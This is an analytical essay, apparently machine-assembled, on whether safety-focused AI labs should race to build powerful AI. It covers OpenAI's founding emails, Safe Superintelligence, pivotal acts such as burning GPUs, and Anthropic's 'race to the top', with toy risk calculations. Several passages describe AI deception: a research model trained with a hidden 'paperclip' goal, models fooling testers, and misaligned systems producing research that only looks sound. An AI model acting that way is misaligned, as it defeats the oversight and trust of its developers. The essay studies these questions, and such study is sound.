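# Building safe AI before others build dangerous AI: whether the aim can guide a safety-focused lab

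## What the argument claims, and the terms it needs

The founders of several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) thought that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they gave that danger as a reason for building it themselves. They argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, and if its danger depends on who builds it and how, then careful people should be among the early builders. Critics answer that a company that joins a race to make it safer also adds a competitor to it, and that the reasoning is convenient for anyone who already wanted to build AI.

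"Powerful AI" is a loose term. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence means systems that surpass human intellect across a broad range of tasks. Catastrophe could come through misuse, as when someone builds a biological weapon with a model's help, or through loss of control over a system whose goals conflict with ours. Alignment is the attempt to prevent that loss of control by getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, even when nobody is watching it. In its 2023 core views, Anthropic compared the difficulty to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice has little hope of spotting a grandmaster's.

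### The labs and the vocabulary

A safety-focused lab is a developer of advanced AI that says reducing the dangers of AI is a main reason it exists, whether or not it succeeds. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, exists to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, as its chief executive Sam Altman restated in *Our principles* (2026). Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how those models should behave, gives the company's mission as seeing the world safely through the transition to transformative AI. Google DeepMind, which combines DeepMind, started in 2010, with the Google Brain team, describes its work as building the next generation of AI systems safely and responsibly. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence, the youngest of the four, in June 2024. Singh's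 *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* puts its reported funding at $8 billion by October 2026.

Google DeepMind fits the label least well, since it is part of a large technology company and presents itself mainly through its science. It belongs on the list because of its founders. One of them, Shane Legg, told Patel in a 2023 interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he had worried about the safety of AGI since well before DeepMind existed.

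The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given time. Entry is a safety-focused lab's decision to build at or near that frontier rather than do something else, such as advocacy or research on weaker models. A race is a contest in which each developer gains by being earlier or more capable than the others and can move faster by putting less into safety. This tradeoff makes the race dangerous, because competition without it would only bring the technology sooner.

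A developer's lead is the time that the next developer needs to match it. The safety tax is the extra time or money spent, or the performance lost, in making a system safe. Suppose a lab is six months ahead. If making its system safe takes four months, the lab can do the work and still be first. If the work takes nine months, the lab has to give up either some safety or its lead. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, complicates this calculation because far more progress may then happen in six months than before. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability growth, alone or by agreement, so that safety work can keep up.

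### The premises

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anything could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought almost certainly nothing could. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He then suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. The email came out in the later lawsuit between the two men. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reprints it, and the lines suggesting the project also appear in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

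Spelled out, the argument has more steps than the email:

1. Powerful AI will arrive whether or not this lab builds it.
2. The chance that its arrival ends in catastrophe depends on who builds it and how.
3. This lab would build it more carefully than the developers who would otherwise be at the frontier, and would stay more careful under competition.
4. From the frontier, the lab can turn its care into lower risk for the world, either by finishing first or by changing how others build.
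5. Entry adds less danger, by speeding up the field and sharpening the race, than the lab's care takes away.

Therefore the lab should enter.

In those lines, Altman states the claim about arrival and assumes the rest. Anthropic's version is more guarded. The company calls its position a "calculated bet" that, *if* powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. This claim is comparative, so it requires only that the lab's systems be safer than those that would otherwise take their place, not that they be safe.

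Anthropic and OpenAI give different reasons why a lab concerned with safety should work at the frontier, rather than publish safety research and leave the building to others. In 2023, Anthropic argued that large models differ in kind from small ones, sometimes through sudden and unpredictable changes, so researchers who work only with weak systems may study the wrong problems. OpenAI's Charter says that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give OpenAI enough influence, so it must be at the cutting edge. Anthropic also calls commercial success central to its mission, because it allows research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

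Short versions of the argument leave out the last premise, that entry removes more danger than it adds. The labs do know about it. In 2023 Anthropic described a difficult trade-off between speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology and leaving the most safety-conscious researchers with systems far behind the frontier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote more bluntly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field", though he thinks that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. That is a judgement about how much danger entry adds and how much it removes, and someone who accepts all the other premises can still reject the conclusion by judging those amounts differently.

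### Two readings of "avoidable"

People who argue about whether the AI danger is avoidable often mean different things. One may be asking whether anyone can prevent powerful AI from arriving, and another whether anyone can prevent a catastrophe once it is on its way. The case for entry holds only if powerful AI can't be prevented but the catastrophe can.

Amodei argues that the danger from an AI system depends on the safeguards its developer installs, how carefully the developer trains the model, how well it can look inside the model, and whether it is willing to hold the model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the view that the odds are fixed, which he compares to rolling "grim cosmic dice". If the danger is the same whoever builds the system, a safety-focused lab achieves nothing by being first.

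The odds could nonetheless be nearly fixed, either very high or very low. Anthropic's core views describe three scenarios for how hard safe AI will be. In the optimistic scenario, catastrophic failures are unlikely regardless, and Anthropic concedes that the stakes of its actions are then much lower. In the pessimistic scenario, no technique prevents serious or catastrophic risk, and the company should instead collect evidence that safety methods fail and warn the world's institutions so that they can stop dangerous AI from being built. The intermediate scenario is the only one in which a careful developer contributes mainly by finding safe ways to train powerful systems and spreading them.

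Anthropic does not claim to know which scenario holds. It warns that signs of the pessimistic one may be sudden and hard to spot, and concludes that it should always act as though it might be in that scenario. This is in tension with building frontier models. Anthropic replies that the work is useful even in the pessimistic scenario, because the failure of its best methods would be a key sign that the problem is insoluble, and because research into those failures could convince others. This is a fair reason to be at the frontier, but it does not support finishing first, since in the pessimistic scenario whoever finishes first causes the catastrophe.

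If people can prevent the arrival itself, nobody needs to race, because the careful course is to prevent it or delay it until someone knows how to build safely. In November 2026 Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. If a pause is infeasible, the lab is making the best of something it cannot prevent. If a pause is undesirable, the lab has a reason to build even in a world that could agree to stop. Amodei's reasons for thinking it undesirable are the benefits of AI, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and his belief that safe AI is possible. But a lab that relies on these reasons can no longer present its work as a response to the inevitable, and has to defend the outcome as one it is choosing.

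The claim that one lab cannot stop powerful AI from arriving is also weaker than the claim that nobody can. An agreement among all the leading developers might change a great deal even if a single company's withdrawal would change little. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published after the company had paused some of its own training in September 2026, declares that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to commit to the same. Such a commitment makes sense only if the labs together have some choice about what arrives. Delaying powerful AI without preventing it may also be worth a good deal if safety researchers can use the time.

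### Two senses of "motivated"

If the middle case is real, a lab can be motivated by safety in a thin or a thick sense. In the thin sense, the aim of getting safe AI built before dangerous AI gives the lab a coherent reason to build, meaning that a sincere and informed person could hold the premises and act on them. In the thick sense, the aim governs what the lab does, so it behaves differently from a company that only wanted to make money or win.

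A lab can easily have a coherent reason for its actions, but that is little evidence that the reason guides them. For example, Anthropic says that commercial success serves its mission. If that is right, releasing a strong product advances the mission. But any technology company would release one too, so an outsider learns nothing from the release about which motive produced it. Outsiders can learn about the lab's motives only when the mission and commercial success require different actions.

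OpenAI's Charter describes such an occasion in advance. If a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years. A company that wanted only to win would have no use for this clause when the moment came. Since honouring the clause would require a far greater sacrifice than writing it did, only honouring it would be strong evidence of OpenAI's motives. Both companies have also reported sacrifices. OpenAI says that its pause in September 2026 put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead. Such sacrifices are the right kind of evidence, but so far the reports come from the companies whose motives are in doubt.

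### Finishing first, or being there

Safety-focused labs have had two goals, often without separating them. One is to finish first, so that the first powerful AI system is safe. What the winner would then do with that system is a further, hard question. The other goal is to work at the frontier to change how everyone builds AI.

Altman's 2015 email is about finishing first, as was the early plan of Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. According to *Book review*, a discussion of the book *The Infinity Machine*, he hoped to bring the best AI developers into a single team, which would have left no rivals to race against. The founding of OpenAI ended that hope. Safe Superintelligence is also near this end. It has one product and plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, though its published statement does not mention beating anybody.

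Amodei states the other goal, which is to show responsible practice at the frontier so that competitors come under pressure to match it. Anthropic calls this the race to the top, and Amodei says it does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". OpenAI's Charter allowed for both goals. The company would try to build AGI itself, but would also count its mission as fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. OpenAI's later statements lean towards the second goal. Altman wrote in April 2026 that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone, and OpenAI has since rejected the idea of a race with a single company as the winner.

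In daily practice the goals look alike, since both require models close to the best in the world, and Amodei grants that the race to the top works better for the leading company. But if a lab that wants to finish first falls behind, it must speed up, or else give up and help someone better placed. If its goal is to influence the other labs, it can keep pursuing that from second place.

### The entry comparison

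A small calculation shows how the premises fit together. It needs four quantities:

- r0, the risk of catastrophe if the lab stays out;
- rs, the risk if the lab enters and finishes first;
- r1, the risk if the lab enters and a rival finishes first;
- w, the lab's chance of finishing first if it enters.

Entry lowers the risk when

w × rs + (1 − w) × r1 < r0.

The left side is the average of the risk if the lab enters and wins and the risk if it enters and loses, weighted by the probability of each. As an illustration, let r0 be 20%, r1 25% and rs 10%, though nobody has measured the real values. The lab then halves the risk if it wins, and raises it somewhat if it enters and loses, because its presence has sped everyone up. With a 30% chance of winning, the total risk is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 25% = 20.5%, so the lab should stay out. With a 40% chance, the total is 19%, so entry helps. The break-even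 value of w is (r1 − r0) / (r1 − rs), which is 5 / 15, or one in three.

If r1 is instead 17% and the other numbers stay the same, a rival's victory is less dangerous when the lab competes than when it stays out, perhaps because the rival has copied some of the lab's precautions. Entry then helps even if the lab never wins.

| Lab's chance of finishing first (w) | Total risk if r1 = 25% | Total risk if r1 = 17% |
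|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 17% |
| 30% | 20.5% | 14.9% |
| one in three | 20% | 14.7% |
| 40% | 19% | 14.2% |

*Illustrative figures, with r0 = 20% and rs = 10%.*

Entering the race halves the risk, from 20% (r0) to 10% (rs), only if the careful lab is certain to win. A lab that underestimates the risk of its own system will also set the break-even too low. If that system would carry a risk of 15% instead of 10%, the break-even in the first example rises from one in three to one in two.

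The lab also cannot adjust the quantities one at a time. Suppose it raises its chance of winning from 30% to 40% by cutting its safety work, and rs rises from 10% to 15% as a result. The total is then 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 25% = 21%, worse than the original 20.5%. If its rivals cut their own safety work in response, r1 rises too.

The hardest quantities to estimate are r0 and r1, because we can observe only one of them. When Patel asked Legg, a founder of DeepMind, about the company's net effect on safety compared with capability, Legg said it was hard to judge and offered only his impression. He thought DeepMind had sped up capabilities, perhaps a little, but that much of the progress would have come before too long anyway. He also hoped its safety group and publications had given the subject some credibility when AGI was still a fringe term.

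People who want a safety-focused lab to finish first rely on w and rs, because they think the lab has a real chance of winning and that its victory would be much safer than a rival's. For those who want the lab at the frontier to raise standards, w matters less, because they expect r1 to fall below r0. Those who want the lab to stay out expect r1 to rise above r0, and they doubt that rs is as low as the lab believes. Some of them add that r0 would fall if the same people and money went into slowing the field. Others reject the calculation altogether because they think it is wrong to build something that may kill a great many people, even if the next builder would do it a little less safely.

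Much of this disagreement is about facts. r0 depends on whether others would build powerful AI anyway, and whether r1 is higher or lower than r0 depends on how rivals react to one more careful competitor. Anyone who assigns a low rs is assuming that the lab will be careful at the end, when care requires the most sacrifice. Whether it can be careful then depends on how long its lead lasts, and whether it still wants to be depends on how money and competition have changed its motive.

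## The view that a safety-focused lab should finish first

Some people think that whoever builds the first sufficiently powerful AI system will be able to decide what happens with all later ones. If they are right, a careful lab may have to win only once, but it will have achieved little if it finishes second, however good its work. This argument, which predates the companies that acted on it, is the best reason a safety-focused lab has for trying to finish first.

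### Why the first system might settle the rest

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At first he wanted to create superintelligence as soon as possible. He soon decided that a superintelligence would be benevolent only if its designers made it so, and the institute turned to the problem of building what he called Friendly AI. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he argued that an AI system able to improve its own design would get better at finding further improvements, so it might go quickly from below human ability to far above it. The future could then depend mainly on the goals of whichever system did this first.

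In the same chapter, Yudkowsky sorted strategies against global risks by how many people have to cooperate. Some need everyone, some need a majority, and some need only one talented and well-funded group. If the first self-improving system settles the outcome, one group that builds it safely can protect everyone else, including people who would never have signed an agreement. Much of the appeal of finishing first is that the plan doesn't have to wait for political agreement.

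The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard name, *decisive strategic advantage*, in *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has this advantage when its technology and other resources put it far enough ahead to take complete control of the world. Whether the leading project gets that far depends on the size of its lead and the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. With a six-month lead, a project would finish a one-week takeoff before the next developer began its own. In a five-year takeoff, the same lead would be only a tenth of the total, and the next developer would have plenty of time to copy or steal the leader's work or hire its staff. Bostrom thought that a takeoff of days would probably produce one winner and a takeoff of decades would probably produce several, while one of months or years could go either way.

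Bostrom expected competition to tempt developers into skimping on safety. He preferred collaboration and did not urge careful people to race. But a reader who accepts his analysis and doubts that collaboration will happen has a reason to want the front-runner to be careful.

### OpenAI's founding emails

In May 2015, Altman asked whether anything could stop humanity from developing AI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that this question led him to propose to Musk in June that the mission be to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He thought this was the safest version of the future. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide, and he suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied that he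 agreed on everything. By November, according to an email that OpenAI later published, the plan included a bylaw requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

The plan was for one lab to finish first and then distribute the power, but the founders' reasons for the two halves are hard to reconcile. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told a journalist in 2016 that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check, which is a reason to want no single winner. The same year, Ilya Sutskever replied to a critic of open-source AI by considering a "hard takeoff", in which a system's abilities increase very fast. He wrote that if this happened and safe AI was also harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe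 kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

By July 2017 Sutskever was planning for OpenAI to build AGI first. The email archives contain his list of what OpenAI needed: the best AI results each year, a cluster of 5,000 graphics processors instead of 600, and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". With enough money, he wrote, OpenAI had a real chance at "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

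The fear that the wrong person would control AGI drove the founders, as did the fear that nobody would be able to control it. Musk felt the first fear strongly. He wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress, and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman raised the same fear about Musk, telling him that the proposed structure gave him a path to absolute control over AGI and that they expected him to keep that control whatever he now intended. They also admitted that they had not seriously considered what success would mean, because the thought had seemed so hubristic.

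This episode is stronger evidence against the view than any forecast. The founders had agreed to build the first general AI together, and two years later they did not trust one another with it. A lab's rivals know it less well than the founders knew one another, so they have even less reason to trust its intentions. Good intentions also don't address the second fear, which only a working method of control can. Brockman expressed that fear in January 2018, when he wrote that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies, and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a race down to the wire.

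Three months later, OpenAI put that thought into its Charter by promising to step aside for a safety-conscious project that was closer to AGI. The promise follows from the finish-first view, because someone who wants the first AGI to be safe should not mind which lab builds it. In a draft announcement from March 2019, OpenAI went further and said it was willing to merge with such an organisation even if its investors then got nothing.

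The clause would be hard to carry out, though. Someone would have to judge whether the other project is safety-conscious and how close it is to success, but OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, and rivals keep their progress secret. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its 2023 statement of strategy, OpenAI still cited the clause as one of the things keeping its incentives in line. Altman's principles of April 2026 leave it out, as index.vn noted in comparing the two texts. By then OpenAI had also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). Leaving the clause out does not withdraw the promise, but it does make it harder to imagine OpenAI keeping it.

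### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and a month later founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, also from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, formerly of Apple (Hetzner, 2024). No other company has committed itself so fully to the finish-first view. At its founding, SSI described itself as the first "straight-shot" lab, meaning that it would try to build superintelligence without selling anything before then. Its founders argued that this would free them from product cycles and short-term commercial pressure, letting them keep safety ahead of capability and "scale in peace".

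SSI kept to the plan at first. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes a company of about twenty people that would release no product before superintelligence, discouraged its staff from naming it on LinkedIn, and made job candidates lock their phones in a signal-blocking cage. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) that SSI had published no research two years after its founding. This secrecy helps SSI in the race because rivals can't copy unpublished work, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the company's safety work is ahead of its capabilities.

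The plan depends on SSI having a better idea than larger labs. Sutskever told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb" from the one at OpenAI. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, as 机器之心 summarises it, he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and argued that more data and computing power would still bring progress, but hardly another leap like those of the past decade. If he is right, a small lab with a better idea can beat larger ones; otherwise SSI's chance of winning is slim, even with the $8 billion that Singh reports. In the same interview, Sutskever also said that he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, so that the world could see it and prepare, which moves him somewhat away from the straight shot.

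In August 2026 Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, announced that the company's first model was days away. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* added that other investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for a product. Much of the article is speculation. The experts it cites believed SSI had built a model that keeps learning after its training, but were not at all certain that it had built a safer one. Two months later Singh described SSI's money and its aim but mentioned no model.

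### What the winner would have to do

Suppose a careful lab finishes first and its system is safe. Other developers are still working, and one of them may build a dangerous system a year later. Unless the first system prevents that or can withstand it, the lab has only delayed the catastrophe.

The entry comparison of the previous section hid this problem inside a single number, rs, the risk if the lab enters and wins. It is possible to split that number up. Let a be the chance that the lab's own system causes the catastrophe, d the chance that a later system does so if nothing stops it, and p the chance that the lab's protective use of its system works. Then

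rs = a + (1 − a) × (1 − p) × d.

In this example, a is 5% and d is 15%. As before, the risk is 20% if the lab stays out and 25% if it enters and a rival wins.

| Chance that the protective use works (p) | Risk if the lab wins (rs) | Chance of winning needed for entry to help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.3% | 87% |
| one in two | 12.1% | 39% |
| two in three | 9.8% | 33% |

*Illustrative figures.*

Most of the value of finishing first comes from what the winner does next. If the lab doesn't use its lead to protect against dangerous AI, winning is hardly better than having stayed out of the race, and the lab would have to be nearly certain of winning before it entered.

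In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagined cautious developers slightly ahead of incautious ones. If they deploy their systems too early, the systems may be dangerous, but if they wait too long, someone less careful will deploy first. Karnofsky recommended working on alignment, looking for evidence of danger and warning others, sharing information selectively, helping to monitor dangerous projects, and quickly deploying systems once they are safe, so that they can guard against unsafe ones. These measures don't require control of the world, but they all take time, which has to come from the lab's lead.

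The most modest use of a lead is defensive work. A lab can have its models find and repair weaknesses in software before other people's models exploit them. In a similar effort in December 2026, after recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, joined the US government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Zvi Mowshowitz describes this in his weekly AI newsletter (*AI #197*, 2026) and remarks that some new capabilities could be terrifying if closed American models did not have a large lead. So a lead can give defenders time. But in this case several competitors acted together with a government, and better encryption does not prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI system.

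A leading lab could also use its system for alignment research. Thousands of copies might do years of research in a few months, and the lab could share the results with its rivals, which would lower the safety tax for everyone. But the lab would already have to trust the system, since a misaligned one could produce research that looks sound and isn't, and the people checking it may not be able to tell.

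Persuading governments is slower but has wider effects, because governments have powers of inspection and enforcement that no company has. A lab with the most capable system can show officials what the system does, including what it does wrong. Governments may also decide to take over the project. OpenAI's founders expected something like this. In the email archives, Brockman sketches a path in July 2017 from non-profit to for-profit to "government project", with a question mark for the date of the last step. A lab that takes this route has to accept that other people will then decide how its system is used.

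### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky doubts that any of these measures would be enough. He favours, or at least takes seriously, a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to move humanity off a dangerous path. In passages of his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that Critch quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he argues that nobody has found a pivotal act that a system could perform while still too weak to be dangerous. Preventing every other developer from building AGI takes a great deal of power, he argues, so a system able to do it would not be safe merely because its abilities were limited. His example of a strong enough act is burning all GPUs, the graphics processors on which developers train their models. That would stop Facebook's AI researchers, his stand-in for whoever comes next, from destroying the world six months later. He considers using a language model to improve public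 debate too weak to stop them.

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, published in April 2022, the researcher Andrew Critch objected to labs planning a pivotal act, and he did so again two months later. He argues that the intention does harm long before anybody carries out the act. If a lab plans to burn the world's GPUs, other labs will fear that it is about to do something drastic and destroy the world by mistake. They will become more desperate to build AGI first, perhaps to perform a pivotal act of their own. The lab also has to hire people who are willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. Its chief executive must then wonder whether one of them will steal a copy of the AGI and use it against the company in the name of some greater good.

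In the figures above, Critch's objection means that the lab's intention raises the risk if a rival wins, because it frightens and hurries the rival. If that risk rises from 25% to 30%, the lab needs about a one in two chance of winning, up from one in three, even when its protective use works two times out of three.

As an alternative, Critch proposes a "pivotal process", in which many companies and states bring about the same change piece by piece. His example is an "AI immune system" made up of a far more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers that seem to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but if some states build the devices and others agree to install them, nobody has to fear that a single lab will suddenly change everything. Critch claims that this process is safer and more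 practical than a lone act, but does not predict that it will succeed.

Yudkowsky replied under the post that the proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and whether the people in charge of the emitters would stay friendly to everyone else. He wrote that he had chosen the example of burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such things are. Other readers raised engineering objections. One pointed out that a non-nuclear pulse weapon is probably still an explosive, so a false alarm means a missile strike, possibly on a computer in China or Russia. Another argued that any system able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be complex and constantly updated, so the rogue AI could probably hack it.

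These replies weaken Critch's example but not his objection, because none of them suggests that a lab planning to burn the world's GPUs wouldn't alarm its rivals. Yudkowsky adds that anything strong enough to work would alarm people, whether one lab did it or forty governments. If both men are right, any use of AI strong enough to work would make the race worse, and rivals would tolerate only uses that are too weak. A lab might try to avoid this problem by hiding its intention, but if it wants to finish first and doesn't explain what it will do afterwards, it leaves others to guess, and they may well guess the worst.

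### Several labs at once

At the end of 2026 no lab had a clear lead, though the argument so far has assumed a clear winner. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and was three points behind it on the Artificial Analysis index. Google also had a new large model, Gemini Neon, and Zvi called the early feedback on it remarkably positive in *AI #196*.

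OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September offers a test of the premise. At the launch, Brockman said that people might look back on this as about the time AGI was created, and perhaps on this model as the first AGI. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* reports the remark, and also that Anthropic had presented its own new models as the leading ones a few days before. If Brockman is right, creating the first AGI did little to settle which lab would lead, since by November Astra's successor was level with a competitor's model on one index and behind it on the other.

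Defenders of the view can answer that the threshold that matters is the point at which AI systems take over AI research, not AGI in this sense. Two labs that are level today may separate quickly once one of them reaches that point. The indices can't rule this out, because they don't show a difference of a few weeks, which might be decisive in a very fast takeoff. But then a lab in a close field could promise only to win by a few weeks at the very end, when the pressure to skip safety work is greatest.

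OpenAI's clause also gives no guidance when competition is close. OpenAI wrote it for a race in which one project is visibly ahead and the others can step aside. When three labs are level and each says it is the careful one, none has an obvious duty to help another.

### What the view needs

A lab that aims to finish first needs a real chance of doing so. Three equal competitors have one chance in three each, which is just the break-even point in the example with a good protective use, and with more competitors each lab's chance falls below it. The people involved are bad at judging these chances. In December 2018 Musk put the probability that OpenAI would matter next to DeepMind and Google, without a dramatic change in its execution and resources, at 0%, "Not 1%". OpenAI then made such a change and caught up. Its success doesn't show that every small lab can do the same, since the labs that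 failed are less well documented. A lab that falls behind may also do harm. The researcher Andrej Karpathy warned Musk that year that if OpenAI couldn't compete seriously, it might make things worse by publishing advances that Google could copy for free.

The lab also has to be much safer than whoever would win in its place. That was plausible when the alternative was a company that gave no thought to the danger, but it is less so now that the likely alternative is another safety-focused lab. Anthropic beating OpenAI, or the reverse, lowers the risk only by the difference in safety between them, and nobody outside the labs has measured that difference for systems more powerful than today's.

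The winning lab's use of its lead must be legitimate as well as feasible. Any protective measure strong enough to stop other developers gives someone power over people who never chose the lab or its board, and naming five trusted people does not solve that. OpenAI promised in its Charter to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", a promise that would be hard to keep from the first day of a decisive strategic advantage. A government or a group of governments could authorise the measure, but the lab would need their agreement before it wins, because afterwards it would be asking for permission while already holding the power.

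In November 2026 critics accused Anthropic of planning to hand control of the future to AI systems, and Amodei replied at length. Zvi thought the accusation was mistaken because, in his view, the company had no plan at all. A week later he used this lack of a plan to argue against building superintelligence. He expects strong pressure to let a superintelligence run things once it exists, and every known way of resisting that pressure looks even worse to him. He concludes that it makes little sense to keep trying to build one if nobody can describe a good outcome, even assuming it does what its makers intend. This argument is a particular problem for a lab that wants to finish first, because the lab has justified its effort by what it will do after it wins.

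## The view that a safety-focused lab should work at the frontier to raise standards

A lab that plans to build powerful AI first has to explain what it will do if it succeeds. Anthropic says it expects other companies to build powerful AI too and tries to make their systems safer, a strategy that avoids much of this difficulty. This "race to the top" can work even if Anthropic doesn't finish first, but only if other companies copy its practices and those practices are good enough.

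### Anthropic's founding argument

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic grew out of measurements he and his colleagues made when training a language model cost $1,000 or $10,000. Models improved predictably as they grew, and the group forecast that this would continue even when training cost $10 billion. The leaders of OpenAI, where they then worked, broadly agreed with the forecast but disagreed with them about safety. All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, they said they left because they wanted a company that put safety first from the start. Some of them had led the training of GPT-3, arguably the first modern large language model, so they had done much to create the technology that worried them.

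Amodei's November 2026 essay argues for working at the frontier mainly as a way to influence competitors, whereas the core views stress research on frontier models and Claude's constitution adds the benefits of commercial success. Anthropic would develop safety methods for others to adopt, set an example that attracts the best staff, and tell the public about the risks it finds. Amodei writes that if this worked, the overall risk from AI would be lower than if Anthropic didn't exist.

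In the entry comparison, this strategy works mainly through r1, the risk if a rival finishes first. We can write that risk as

r1 = r0 × (1 − q × e) + s

where r0 is the risk if the lab stays out, q is how far rivals adopt its practices (from 0 to 1), e is the share of the risk that those practices remove when a company adopts them fully, and s is the risk that the lab adds by speeding up the field. Suppose r0 is 20% and s is three percentage points. If the practices remove half the risk, rivals need to adopt only 30% of them for the lab to break even. If the practices remove a tenth of the risk, r1 is 21% even when every rival adopts all of them, and the lab has made things worse.

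### Research on frontier models

Some safety methods work only with capable models. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model replaces some of the human feedback in training by judging answers against written principles, so it must be capable enough to judge them. Some problems may also appear only in capable models. Anthropic warned in 2023 that if a model behaves well even in very hard tests, alignment may have turned out to be easy, or the model may be good at deceiving its testers. The company hoped to tell these cases apart through mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network is computing.

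Vox reported on one such project that year. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was preparing a version of Claude with a public goal, such as being helpful, and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to know whether standard training would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, suggested that it might, because simple deception is inefficient. Hubinger replied that if it did, they wouldn't know whether they had tried hard enough to make the model deceptive.

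People can't settle that by reasoning alone. But the project used a variant of a model that Vox called very similar to OpenAI's, so it shows that the researchers needed a strong model they were free to retrain. It doesn't show that they needed the strongest model in the world.

One commenter on Anthropic's 2023 post drew the opposite conclusion from the company's reasoning. Anthropic had reported that a slight increase in size takes models from almost no correct answers in three-digit addition to about 80%. The commenter argued that if nobody can predict such jumps, dangerous abilities may arrive in the same way, so a prudent lab would stop scaling and first work out what had changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4. An Anthropic researcher wrote in the same discussion that the company collectively gave roughly equal odds to its optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. The researcher called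 a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic one "absolutely terrifying" and added that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against catastrophe. Those odds support studying frontier models much more strongly than they support advancing the frontier.

### Methods and policies that spread

Safety research lowers the risk from rivals' systems only if the rivals use it. They do so readily when it also improves their products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, was already very common by 2023. Anthropic counts RLHF as safety research, but acknowledges that others in the field dispute this because the method also makes money. The dispute matters to the race to the top because a method that makes AI more useful also gives everyone a reason to build more of it. A method that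 makes AI safer but somewhat reduces its performance would avoid that side effect, though competitors would have less reason to adopt it.

The best-known case of copying involves Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic announced its plan for such a commitment in its 2023 core views and released the policy later that year, pledging to hold back models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards. Amodei hoped the policy would push competitors to make similar promises and eventually lead to binding regulation. When TIME published *Inside Anthropic* in 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both released similar policies.

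The order of events fits Amodei's account, but it doesn't show how much Anthropic caused, because all three companies were under similar pressure at the time. The Biden administration, for instance, obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also employed people with the same worries, who might well have written some policy anyway. Anthropic more plausibly affected the timing and form of those policies than whether they existed at all.

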